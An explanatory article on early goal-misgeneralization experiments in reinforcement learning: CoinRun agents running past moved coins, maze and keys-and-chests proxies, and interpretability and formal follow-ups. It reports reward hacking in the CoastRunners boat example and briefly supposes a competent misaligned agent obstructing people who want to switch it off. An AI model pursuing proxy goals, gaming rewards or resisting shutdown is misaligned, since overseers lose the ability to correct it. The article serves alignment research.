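# CoinRun and other early experiments on goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

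## From a theoretical worry to a set of experiments

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey trained agents to play CoinRun, then moved the coin. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over pits, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The group built three more experiments from two other games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the final account of all four in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

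Two years before the experiments, other researchers had predicted this kind of failure purely by reasoning about how such agents learn.

### How the agents learned to play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent here is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. At each step it receives the current 64-by-64-pixel picture of the game and outputs an action, such as a jump. The game then returns a number called the reward, which in CoinRun is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The rule that turns pictures into actions is called the policy, and training adjusts the weights so the policy collects more reward.

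The coin comes only at the end of a long run of moves, so the training program has to work out which of those moves deserve credit. For this purpose the networks had two outputs. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose the critic's estimate is 6 before a jump and 8 after it. The jump went about two points better than expected, and training makes the actor likelier to jump in similar pictures. This surplus is called the advantage, and its simplest form is

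$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate for the situation at that step, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later reward. The experiments used a discount of 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 9 of its 10 points.

The actor does not use the critic when it chooses a move. In the group's forum write-up, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out that the actor may therefore choose a move that the critic rates as poor (jbkjr is Koch's user name).

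The method for adjusting the weights was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO alternates between collecting play with the current policy and making several passes over that play to improve the policy. Several passes over the same play can push the policy much too far, so PPO caps the benefit of any one change. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A_t$ be the estimated advantage. Training then tries to increase the average of

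$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The "clip" term holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The CoinRun agents used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If an action with a probability of 10 percent turned out well, raising its probability above 12 percent in that round brings no further gain, and if it turned out badly, neither does lowering it below 8 percent. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO is still a reference point for newer methods, including the one for language models in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

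This procedure doesn't tell the agent what the reward is for. The reward is a number that makes some actions more likely and others less likely, and it has no further influence on what the agent does once training ends. If the coin is at the end of every training level, a policy that heads for coins earns the same reward as one that heads for the end of the level, so something other than the reward must determine which policy the agent learns.

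### Levels that an agent cannot memorize

A test of this prediction needs agents that have learned to play in general, because an agent that has memorized a list of button presses has no skill to carry into a new situation. Procgen, a suite of 16 games, suits such a test because a program generates each level, making the supply practically endless. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built it because they distrusted the Atari games that researchers then used as a standard test. Agents in those games see almost the same screens repeatedly, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

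Two experiments by Cobbe and colleagues show how much this matters. In the first, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents with small training sets did much worse on the new levels than on those they had trained on, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In the second, they trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents got through the first several levels competently, but shuffling the sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games.

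Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, ten times that upper figure, so a shortage of levels is not a plausible explanation for their agents' behavior. But a level generator varies only what its designers programmed it to vary. In CoinRun, it changes the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles. The player always starts at the far left, and the coin is always at the far right. Training on 100,000 levels can therefore make an agent good at jumping, but it provides no evidence about whether the goal is to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

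### The worry before the evidence

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the theoretical case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network that scores well. That network may itself carry out a search, comparing possible plans by some internal standard, and they called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training tests only whether the internal standard leads to high scores on the training data, so the standard may differ from the reward even when the reward matches what the programmers want. They therefore divided the problem of getting the right goal into outer alignment, the match between the reward and what the programmers want, and inner alignment, the match between the network's internal standard and the reward.

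Their illustration is a maze in which every door happens to be red. The reward and its rival are

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reaches a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reaches something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In training, all the doors are red, so seeking doors and seeking red objects are equally successful. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects, it may go to the doors, or it may navigate just as reliably to the red objects, in which case "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Hubinger and colleagues also compared training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, though some people choose not to have children. They offered this as an analogy and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

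One of their terms, the behavioral objective, turned out to be especially useful for experiments. It means the goal that an agent appears to pursue, judged from its behavior alone, so an experimenter can look for it without examining the network's internals or deciding whether the network performs any search.

In a short 2019 forum note on two-dimensional robustness, Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, proposed dividing robustness, the ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions, into two quantities, one for skill and one for aim. Researchers usually treat it as one. An agent that loses its skill in a new place flounders, but one that keeps its skill while pursuing the wrong aim may do real damage, for instance by obstructing people who want to switch it off. More robustness is therefore not always better, since a confused system may be preferable to one that stays competent at the wrong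 thing. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately. In 2020 Evan Hubinger named robustness of aim "objective robustness", and the 2021 group adopted the term.

By then, the forum had two concrete proposals for producing the failure on purpose. Matthew Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. In training, there are fewer keys than chests, so grabbing every key in sight is a good strategy. The test has more keys than chests, to see whether the agent keeps hoarding keys it has no use for. Hubinger proposed training an agent in a maze where a green arrow marks the exit. In the test, the maze is larger and the arrow is somewhere else, and the agent can go to the exit, go to the arrow or get lost.

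It was not obvious that either would work. Hubinger worried that the result might be trivial, since nobody should be surprised when an agent picks the wrong goal if the experimenter has made two goals identical in training. Hubinger thought this observation captured a good part of the problem, but wanted a setting natural enough to show that the ambiguity also arises when nobody creates it deliberately. Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, worried that agents trained in simple mazes might not acquire general skills and would probably fail in a larger maze.

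Procgen largely answers Shah, since its levels force agents to learn some general skill. CoinRun also answers Hubinger's concern better than the other three experiments do. In those three, the group altered the training levels to create the ambiguity. CoinRun's designers had already placed the coin at the far right in the released game, so the group changed only the test.

### The project and its change of name

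The five authors met through AI Safety Camp, which forms small teams for AI safety research. Shah and Hubinger advised them. They posted a preprint in May 2021 and the forum write-up on 23 June. Langosco and Sharkey presented the work as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* at an ICML workshop the same year.

David Krueger, of the University of Cambridge, joined after the preprint, and the paper appeared at the main ICML conference in July 2022 under its new title. The proceedings list Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger as authors, but no longer Le. The online version also lists Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. The paper's formal definition is based on his earlier work on distinguishing agents from devices.

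The new name came from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, which was still forthcoming and came out three months after the conference. Shah and colleagues distinguish a flawed specification from a correct one that still leads to an undesired goal.

The problem of rewards that do not capture what their designers want, often called reward misspecification, already had a famous example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. jbkjr and Langosco hoped their clips would do for this newer problem what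 the boat clip had done for reward misspecification, especially among machine learning researchers outside the alignment community, since many people inside it already took the problem for granted. Neel Nanda, commenting on the post, thought the boat clip had succeeded because it was funny and easy to share, and urged them to cut their own videos down to a few seconds.

Unlike the boat, which scored very well on a wrong reward, the CoinRun agent had the right reward but scored badly on it once the coin had moved.

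*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in one system, since designers may write an imperfect reward and the agent may then generalize badly from it. The paper uses the CoinRun agent to explain how a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, so the hope for the clips has at least partly come true.

Langosco and colleagues call their results the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their conference abstract uses the safer wording "first explicit empirical demonstrations". Researchers already knew that image classifiers can rely on features that merely accompany the right answer in training, and the paper treats this as a closely related problem. But a classifier's wrong answer could come from either poor skill or a wrong aim, and it is hard to tell which. When a character crosses a whole level of hazards and runs past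 the coin, there is much less doubt that its aim is wrong. Langosco and colleagues name no earlier demonstration in reinforcement learning. Nobody in the forum discussion offered one either, and Shah was glad there that the experiments had "finally been run".

The group also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had already trained and published, using levels where the coin had been moved. It too went straight to the end of the level unless it bumped into the coin by accident, so the failure existed before the group demonstrated it.

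## Four game experiments and a large-scale repeat of one

Langosco and colleagues trained all the agents except that borrowed one themselves, using nearly the same method in every game. They ran PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours per agent on a graphics processor. The network had no memory, so it chose each move from the current image alone. They then tested the trained agent, without further training, on altered levels of a kind that had not appeared in training. They repeated the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights, and saw the same behavior each time.

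An altered level can show what goal an agent is pursuing only if the agent can still play it. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give an example in which changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's input image makes it stop acting competently. This is a capability generalization failure, so the agent's behavior doesn't indicate its goal. The four experiments changed only the position, number or look of a few objects.

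### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the rules of CoinRun. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 steps. With enough levels and enough training, agents learn to play almost perfectly, so a bad score after such training is probably not due to the difficulty of the game.

In the test levels, the group put the coin at a random reachable spot, and the agent generally ran past it to the wall at the right end, where nothing happens if the agent arrives without the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and found it jumping up and down against the wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

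Langosco and colleagues inferred from this behavior that the agent had learned a proxy, a goal that leads to the same behavior as the intended one in training but can diverge from it later. The proxy was moving right. The clips would also fit an agent that was heading for a tall wall, so the group ran separate tests to distinguish the two explanations.

How thoroughly the agent ignores the coin is harder to establish than the clips suggest, because a character that crosses a whole level will often bump into the coin on the way, whatever its goal. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, but a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead stops. That's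 plausible, since a character that dies early never gets to the coins further on.

Langosco and colleagues also estimated the accident rate by calculating how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. An agent that ignores the coin should roughly match this baseline. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than that, even though the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The coin therefore seems to have attracted the agent somewhat, and saying that the agent "ignores the coin" is a little too strong.

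Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no such pull toward the coin. Averaged over ten random seeds, their agents scored almost the same with a visible coin as with an invisible one, which suggests that they took coins only by accident. These agents were trained with a different learning algorithm, had a network with memory, and saw about 100 million levels in training, a thousand times as many as the original agents. Any of these differences might explain the different results.

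### Two mazes

Procgen's Maze game puts a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese at a random spot. The walls differ from level to level, and the mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. Langosco and colleagues adapted Hubinger's proposal for the experiment known as Maze I. In training, the cheese always lay in the top right corner, and in the test it could lie anywhere. In the test, the agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese. It had clearly kept its ability to navigate, because the only open passage to the corner may first lead down or to the left, but it was using the location as a proxy for the cheese. The agent still favored the corner when the group trained it with cheese placed somewhere near the corner, which they found somewhat surprising.

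CoinRun and Maze I both test whether an agent has learned to seek an object with a certain appearance or to go to a certain position or in a certain direction. Maze II moves the goal around during training, so the agent has to recognize it by sight. In 2021 the group trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. For the 2022 paper they trained an agent on a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding cases in which the only way to the gem led through the line. In both versions, the agent appeared to have identified its goal by color rather than shape.

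Maze II is a weaker example of a wrong goal than the others. The intended goal in CoinRun is clearly the coin, but a designer who rewards reaching a yellow line might want the agent to seek lines or yellow things. Langosco and colleagues therefore count the result as goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant lines.

### Keys and chests

The last experiment carries out Barnett's proposal in an adapted version of Heist, another Procgen game. Since each chest uses up a key, the largest number of chests the agent can open in a level with $K$ keys and $C$ chests is

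$$\min(K, C).$$

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In a level with 4 keys and 8 chests, the agent can use every key to open a chest and get a reward, and chests are easy to find, so collecting as many keys as possible is a good strategy. The test levels reversed the ratio. With 8 keys and 4 chests, the agent can still open only 4 chests, so half the keys are useless.

The agent still routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which gained it nothing and delayed its rewards. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Its average reward was much lower than on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues describe the proxy as gathering keys, a goal that had been useful only for opening chests.

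### The color test with a thousand agents

A handful of training runs can't show how much a result depends on luck, but training each agent takes 30 hours or more, so a large sample takes a long time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore looked for a faster way to study Maze II in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They first reran the original experiment with the group's code and again saw the agent go for the yellow gem.

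They also found that the agent often could not see the line. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent cannot choose a line that is missing from its picture, so the 89 percent figure is weak evidence of a preference for color.

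Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colors and fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million maze attempts.

They measured skill by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 on average, and an agent moving at random needed 96. They measured preference by recording which object the agent reached first, though it could reach one by accident. When they put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, the agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time on its way to the line, so they treated a choice rate of 80 percent as a full preference.

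The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line and differed only in their random seeds. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several equally skilled agents had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. A general preference for color over shape doesn't explain this change, since green is no closer to yellow than red is.

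They attribute this to the way the network receives a picture, as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together without blue. During training, an agent earns the same reward whether it finds the yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the line from training, and a red line is invisible. Such an agent will tend to choose a green line over a yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape. It will also choose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for color. An agent that relies on the red channel will do the reverse.

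If this is right, the background should matter, because the game's background textures are not equally bright in all three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Each agent's choice in that test also helped predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for a little over half of the variation among agents ($R^2 = 0.56$).

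That leaves nearly half unexplained, and one result fits the explanation badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel contains the line. They expected these agents to keep choosing lines, but about half went for the gem when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers say they don't know why. Dorn, Alex and Krueger describe a similar difficulty in another simple environment in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice among them was "often inexplicable".

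The interpretation that agents prefer color to shape therefore holds only for particular pairs of objects. If the group had used a green line in its test, it might well have reported a mixed result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek still expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference of this kind, and concede that a 5 by 5 maze may be too simple to reveal it. Their results weaken this explanation of goal misgeneralization but support its existence. Many of their agents navigated equally well but went to different objects only because their random seeds differed.

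Some of the differences were very rare. In another experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which shows up in all three color channels, and then faced 11 different pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 1,000 levels per pair, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a strong preference. But a search through so many agents and comparisons will turn up a few flukes, and they think one of their own odd results was probably a fluke. An experimenter who trained five agents would almost certainly not see such rare behavior, and training hundreds of copies of a leading AI model to look for it would be far too expensive.

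### The objection from ambiguous training

An obvious objection, close to Hubinger's worry about a trivial result, is that the CoinRun agent did nothing wrong. Its training rewarded both goals equally, and the experimenters only afterwards counted one of them as wrong.

Langosco and colleagues accept that the training was ambiguous and reply that this ambiguity is the problem. They compare it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior. Many different rewards fit the same behavior. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward would not change the behavior, but the rest is not. Someone who watches a neighbor walk to the same corner every morning cannot tell whether she goes there for the bakery or the bus stop. If the bakery moves, her next walk will show which one it was. The CoinRun agent's history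 of moves and rewards was ambiguous in the same way, because its training never included a level in which the coin had moved.

People playing CoinRun would probably guess that the coin matters because they know coins from other games, but an agent that starts from random weights has no such knowledge. Its designers would have to notice the ambiguity and add levels that resolve it. This is easy with one coin and much harder when thousands of features happen to stay the same throughout training.

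The objection also doesn't cover every case. In Keys and Chests, picking up a key never earned any reward, so the training did contain evidence that keys were only a means to an end. The same is true of shields in Monster Gridworld, an environment built by Shah and colleagues. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the long games.

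Simple arithmetic shows why such evidence may not be enough. Suppose the intended goal and the proxy separate in only a small share $\alpha$ of training levels, and the highest reward for a level is $R_{\max}$. An agent that does perfectly well everywhere else and pursues the proxy in those levels loses, on average, at most

$$\alpha R_{\max}.$$

If the two goals conflict in one level out of 1,000 and a coin is worth 10 points, pursuing the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average score could therefore produce an agent with either goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that training for the highest average reward can still lead to goal misgeneralization if situations where the goals call for different behavior are rare enough. How rare depends on the case,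 and in CoinRun, moving the coin in even a small share of training levels made a large difference.

### How often the failure happens

The experiments show that skilled agents can pursue the wrong goal after training on a correct reward, but not how often this happens in systems that people rely on. Langosco and colleagues conceded in the 2021 version of their paper that the experiments "do not prove" that such failures "will occur in problems of interest". They argue that the failure could occur elsewhere because its two conditions are common. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. They reason that almost every real task needs varied training and that complex environments are full of proxies. But they also say that an agent may meet both conditions and still learn the intended goal, so the argument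 makes the failure plausible without establishing how likely it is.

Published examples are a poor guide to how often goal misgeneralization occurs, because researchers look for them and may not report failed attempts. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to show the failure. They had to adjust Monster Gridworld a good deal, for instance by making the monsters faster after early agents simply ran away from them. They also tried other ideas that never produced an example clean enough to publish.

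Shah and colleagues proposed a more informative measurement, which is to vary features in the test that stay fixed in training and find what fraction of them produce the failure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves in this direction with agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 altered environments. It treats the problem as one of predicting, from how an agent was trained, which goal it will pursue in a new environment.

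## What the agents had learned: evidence from inside the networks and a formal test

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already found what looked like a coin detector in the kind of agent that runs past coins, although such an agent might seem to have no use for one. In *Understanding RL Vision*, they trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels until it failed only about one level in 200, then examined what its critic responded to. Since the coin is the only reward, the critic in effect estimates the chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

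A network processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. Hilton and colleagues grouped the activations of one middle layer into a few recurring patterns, called features, and labeled each by looking at the image patches that triggered it most strongly. One feature responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws, enemies or the edges of platforms. They then used attribution, a way of estimating how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate, and coins appeared to raise it. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall resembled a coin.

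This was the published agent that the 2021 group had borrowed and seen run past moved coins. jbkjr and Langosco wanted to know whether its critic still valued a moved coin while the actor ignored it, or whether both ignored it. They applied the same tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and no single feature picked out coins. Several features responded to coins along with buzzsaws or colored ground, a result they called "somewhat inconclusive". In one whole game they followed, the estimate rose far more when the agent approached the right-hand wall than when the coin came into view.

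Jacob Hilton, the lead author of the earlier study, replied under the forum post. Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but saw several problems with the analysis of its network:

- The network had trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the character's speed as two gray squares in the corner of the picture. The altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks them, so more had changed than the position of the coin.
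- The group had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their effect. The coin feature might still raise the estimate there, but too weakly to make the list. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their effect on altered ones.
- If the coin feature did matter less, either the early layers were responding less to a moved coin or the later layers were giving that response less weight. Hilton guessed that both were happening.
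- Labeling a feature by its most extreme examples can mislead, since coins may appear in most of those examples even if the feature gives them little weight.

These objections leave the agent's behavior as clear as before, but they leave the claim about its critic resting mainly on a single game.

### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues used a simpler test that did not require choosing features. They took 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage.

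Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels the critic's estimate was most sensitive to. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are weaker evidence because they often showed effects in implausible directions. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The researchers therefore looked only at the size of each effect, and they concede that the coin might still matter somewhat.

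The critic had apparently learned to value the end wall. The group then made the wall passable to test whether the actor was also heading for it. In a typical game, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the character stood just left of the wall, where the coin usually was during training. An actor with the critic's goal would stop there or come back after passing through the wall. In all 114 trials in which the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

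"Reach the wall" therefore describes the critic's proxy, and "move right" describes the actor's. The difference makes sense given what each output was trained to do. The critic had to predict reward, and a wall at the end of the level was a reliable sign that reward was close. The actor only had to choose the next move, and moving right was nearly always a good one. Because the game ended at the coin, the actor never had to learn when to stop.

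Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases even though they share the layers that process the picture. This means that the two tend toward different solutions when the training data allow several. An agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one, so checking the critic alone would not be enough.

### Cheese and corner in one network

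The maze agents show in more detail how a network can contain more than one proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of them, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region of a different size. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the agent whose cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares during training.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some point, so "goes to the corner" would be a poor description of this agent. Predictions based on three distances, one from the cheese to the corner and two from the cheese to the fork, measured in different ways, were right 82.4 percent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time, so using the distances removed more than a third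 of the errors.

One measure, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the mouse's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps it would have to walk. Cheese that looks close seems to attract the mouse even when walls make the route long. The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. Even two goals don't explain every outcome, because in some mazes the mouse reached neither target. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a separate project on the same network, also describes rare cases in which the mouse got stuck somewhere unexpected.

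About halfway through, the network represents the picture as 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 in which the location of the high values matched the location of the cheese. To check that the network used this information, they replaced the activations in those channels with activations recorded in a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels thus affect behavior mostly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too.

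Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

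In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. They built a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding that one drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

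This asymmetry affects how the channels should be interpreted. Mini and colleagues describe them as representations of a goal, but the channels might only record where the cheese is, while another part of the network produces the tendency to approach it. If the cheese vector controlled the strength of that tendency, adding it should have made the mouse more inclined to approach the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which fits a record of location at least as well as a goal. Under either interpretation, the network has information about where the cheese is, so a lack of that information can't explain why the agent fails to reach the cheese in some mazes.

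### When behavior counts as a goal

All of these findings use the word "goal" for something that researchers infer from behavior or from activations. The 2021 group saw that this is harder to define than it looks. Evan Hubinger had defined the behavioral objective as the reward that a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning would recover from an agent's behavior. If the method assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, it can always find a reward that fits. For a policy $\pi$ that chooses the action $\pi(s)$ in situation $s$, one such reward is

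$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every policy gets a perfect score on its own version of this reward, so even an agent whose character is stuck in a pit counts as fully competent, and capability generalization failures are ruled out by definition. The method could allow for mistakes, but someone would have to decide which behaviors are mistakes and which reflect odd preferences. Using only a limited record of behavior does not help either, because it brings back the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

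The group distinguished two ways of dealing with this. In the objective-focused approach, which Hubinger favors, researchers look for a reward that would be right in every situation and then try to make sure the network adopts it as its own objective. This is most useful if networks contain objectives that researchers can find and read. In the generalization-focused approach, which Rohin Shah strongly prefers, researchers look for a reward that produces good behavior in training and then try to make sure the agent behaves acceptably elsewhere. In CoinRun, researchers taking the first approach would examine what objective the network has, while those taking the second would examine how the agent behaves when they move the coin, whether or not the network has an objective.

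Shah's approach works without a definition of a goal, but it doesn't draw a sharp line between lost skill and misdirected skill. The group accepted this and described a spectrum between them. They thought it more natural to say that the CoinRun agent can cross levels and is trying to reach the end than to say that it simply lacks the skill of pursuing coins, because the first description explains far more of its behavior.

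### A test for goal-directed behavior

The 2022 paper tries to define "more natural" precisely. At David Krueger's suggestion, it uses an existing method for comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what an agent did in one game. The first is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the second is that it was a device, meaning that it followed a fixed rule for reacting to what it observed.

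The goal-directed explanation starts with a list $\mathcal{R}$ of possible rewards. Each reward $R$ gets a prior weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, which expresses how plausible it is before anyone sees the agent play. The next step is to work out how probable the trajectory would be if the agent were pursuing that reward. The weighted average over the whole list is the agent mixture:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R).$$

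The device mixture does the same with a set $\Pi$ of possible rules $d$:

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d \in \Pi} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d).$$

By Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The low reward shows that something went wrong, and the inequality shows that the behavior still looks goal-directed. The same calculation gives a probability for each reward on the list, so it can also suggest which goal the agent is pursuing.

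The definition avoids the trivial goal in two ways. The list can leave out rewards such as $R_\pi$, which merely restate the agent's moves. The mixture also averages over the whole list, so nobody can pick the best-fitting goal afterwards and ignore the goals that fit badly.

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20 by 20 grid. Each possible goal was to reach one square, and all squares had equal weight. The devices reacted only to the kind of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty space. Both the goal and device explanations allowed for some random moves. The results below are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

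| Behavior | As an agent | As a device |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Mostly wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The second row is goal misgeneralization. The difference between the two numbers is $30 - 14.1 = 15.9$, and

$$e^{15.9} \approx 8{,}000{,}000.$$

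The behavior is therefore about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The goal has moved and the reward is low, so both parts of the definition hold.

The third row is a capability generalization failure, in which the policy can follow only one fixed route and moves at random until it happens to cross it. The device explanation fits this behavior better by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The paper gives a 6.7 percent probability that this policy is an agent, which implies odds closer to 14 to 1, presumably because the numbers in the table are rounded. The classification is correct but much less decisive than the others, as one would expect when neither explanation predicts random movement well.

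Langosco and colleagues scripted these trajectories rather than taking them from a trained network. They imitated what they had seen in the maze experiments, for instance by drawing the shortest path to the goal's old position. The exercise therefore shows that the definition gives sensible answers in cases where the right answer was already clear. It provides no new evidence that the CoinRun agent pursues a goal, which still has to come from watching the agent play and from the tests with the wall.

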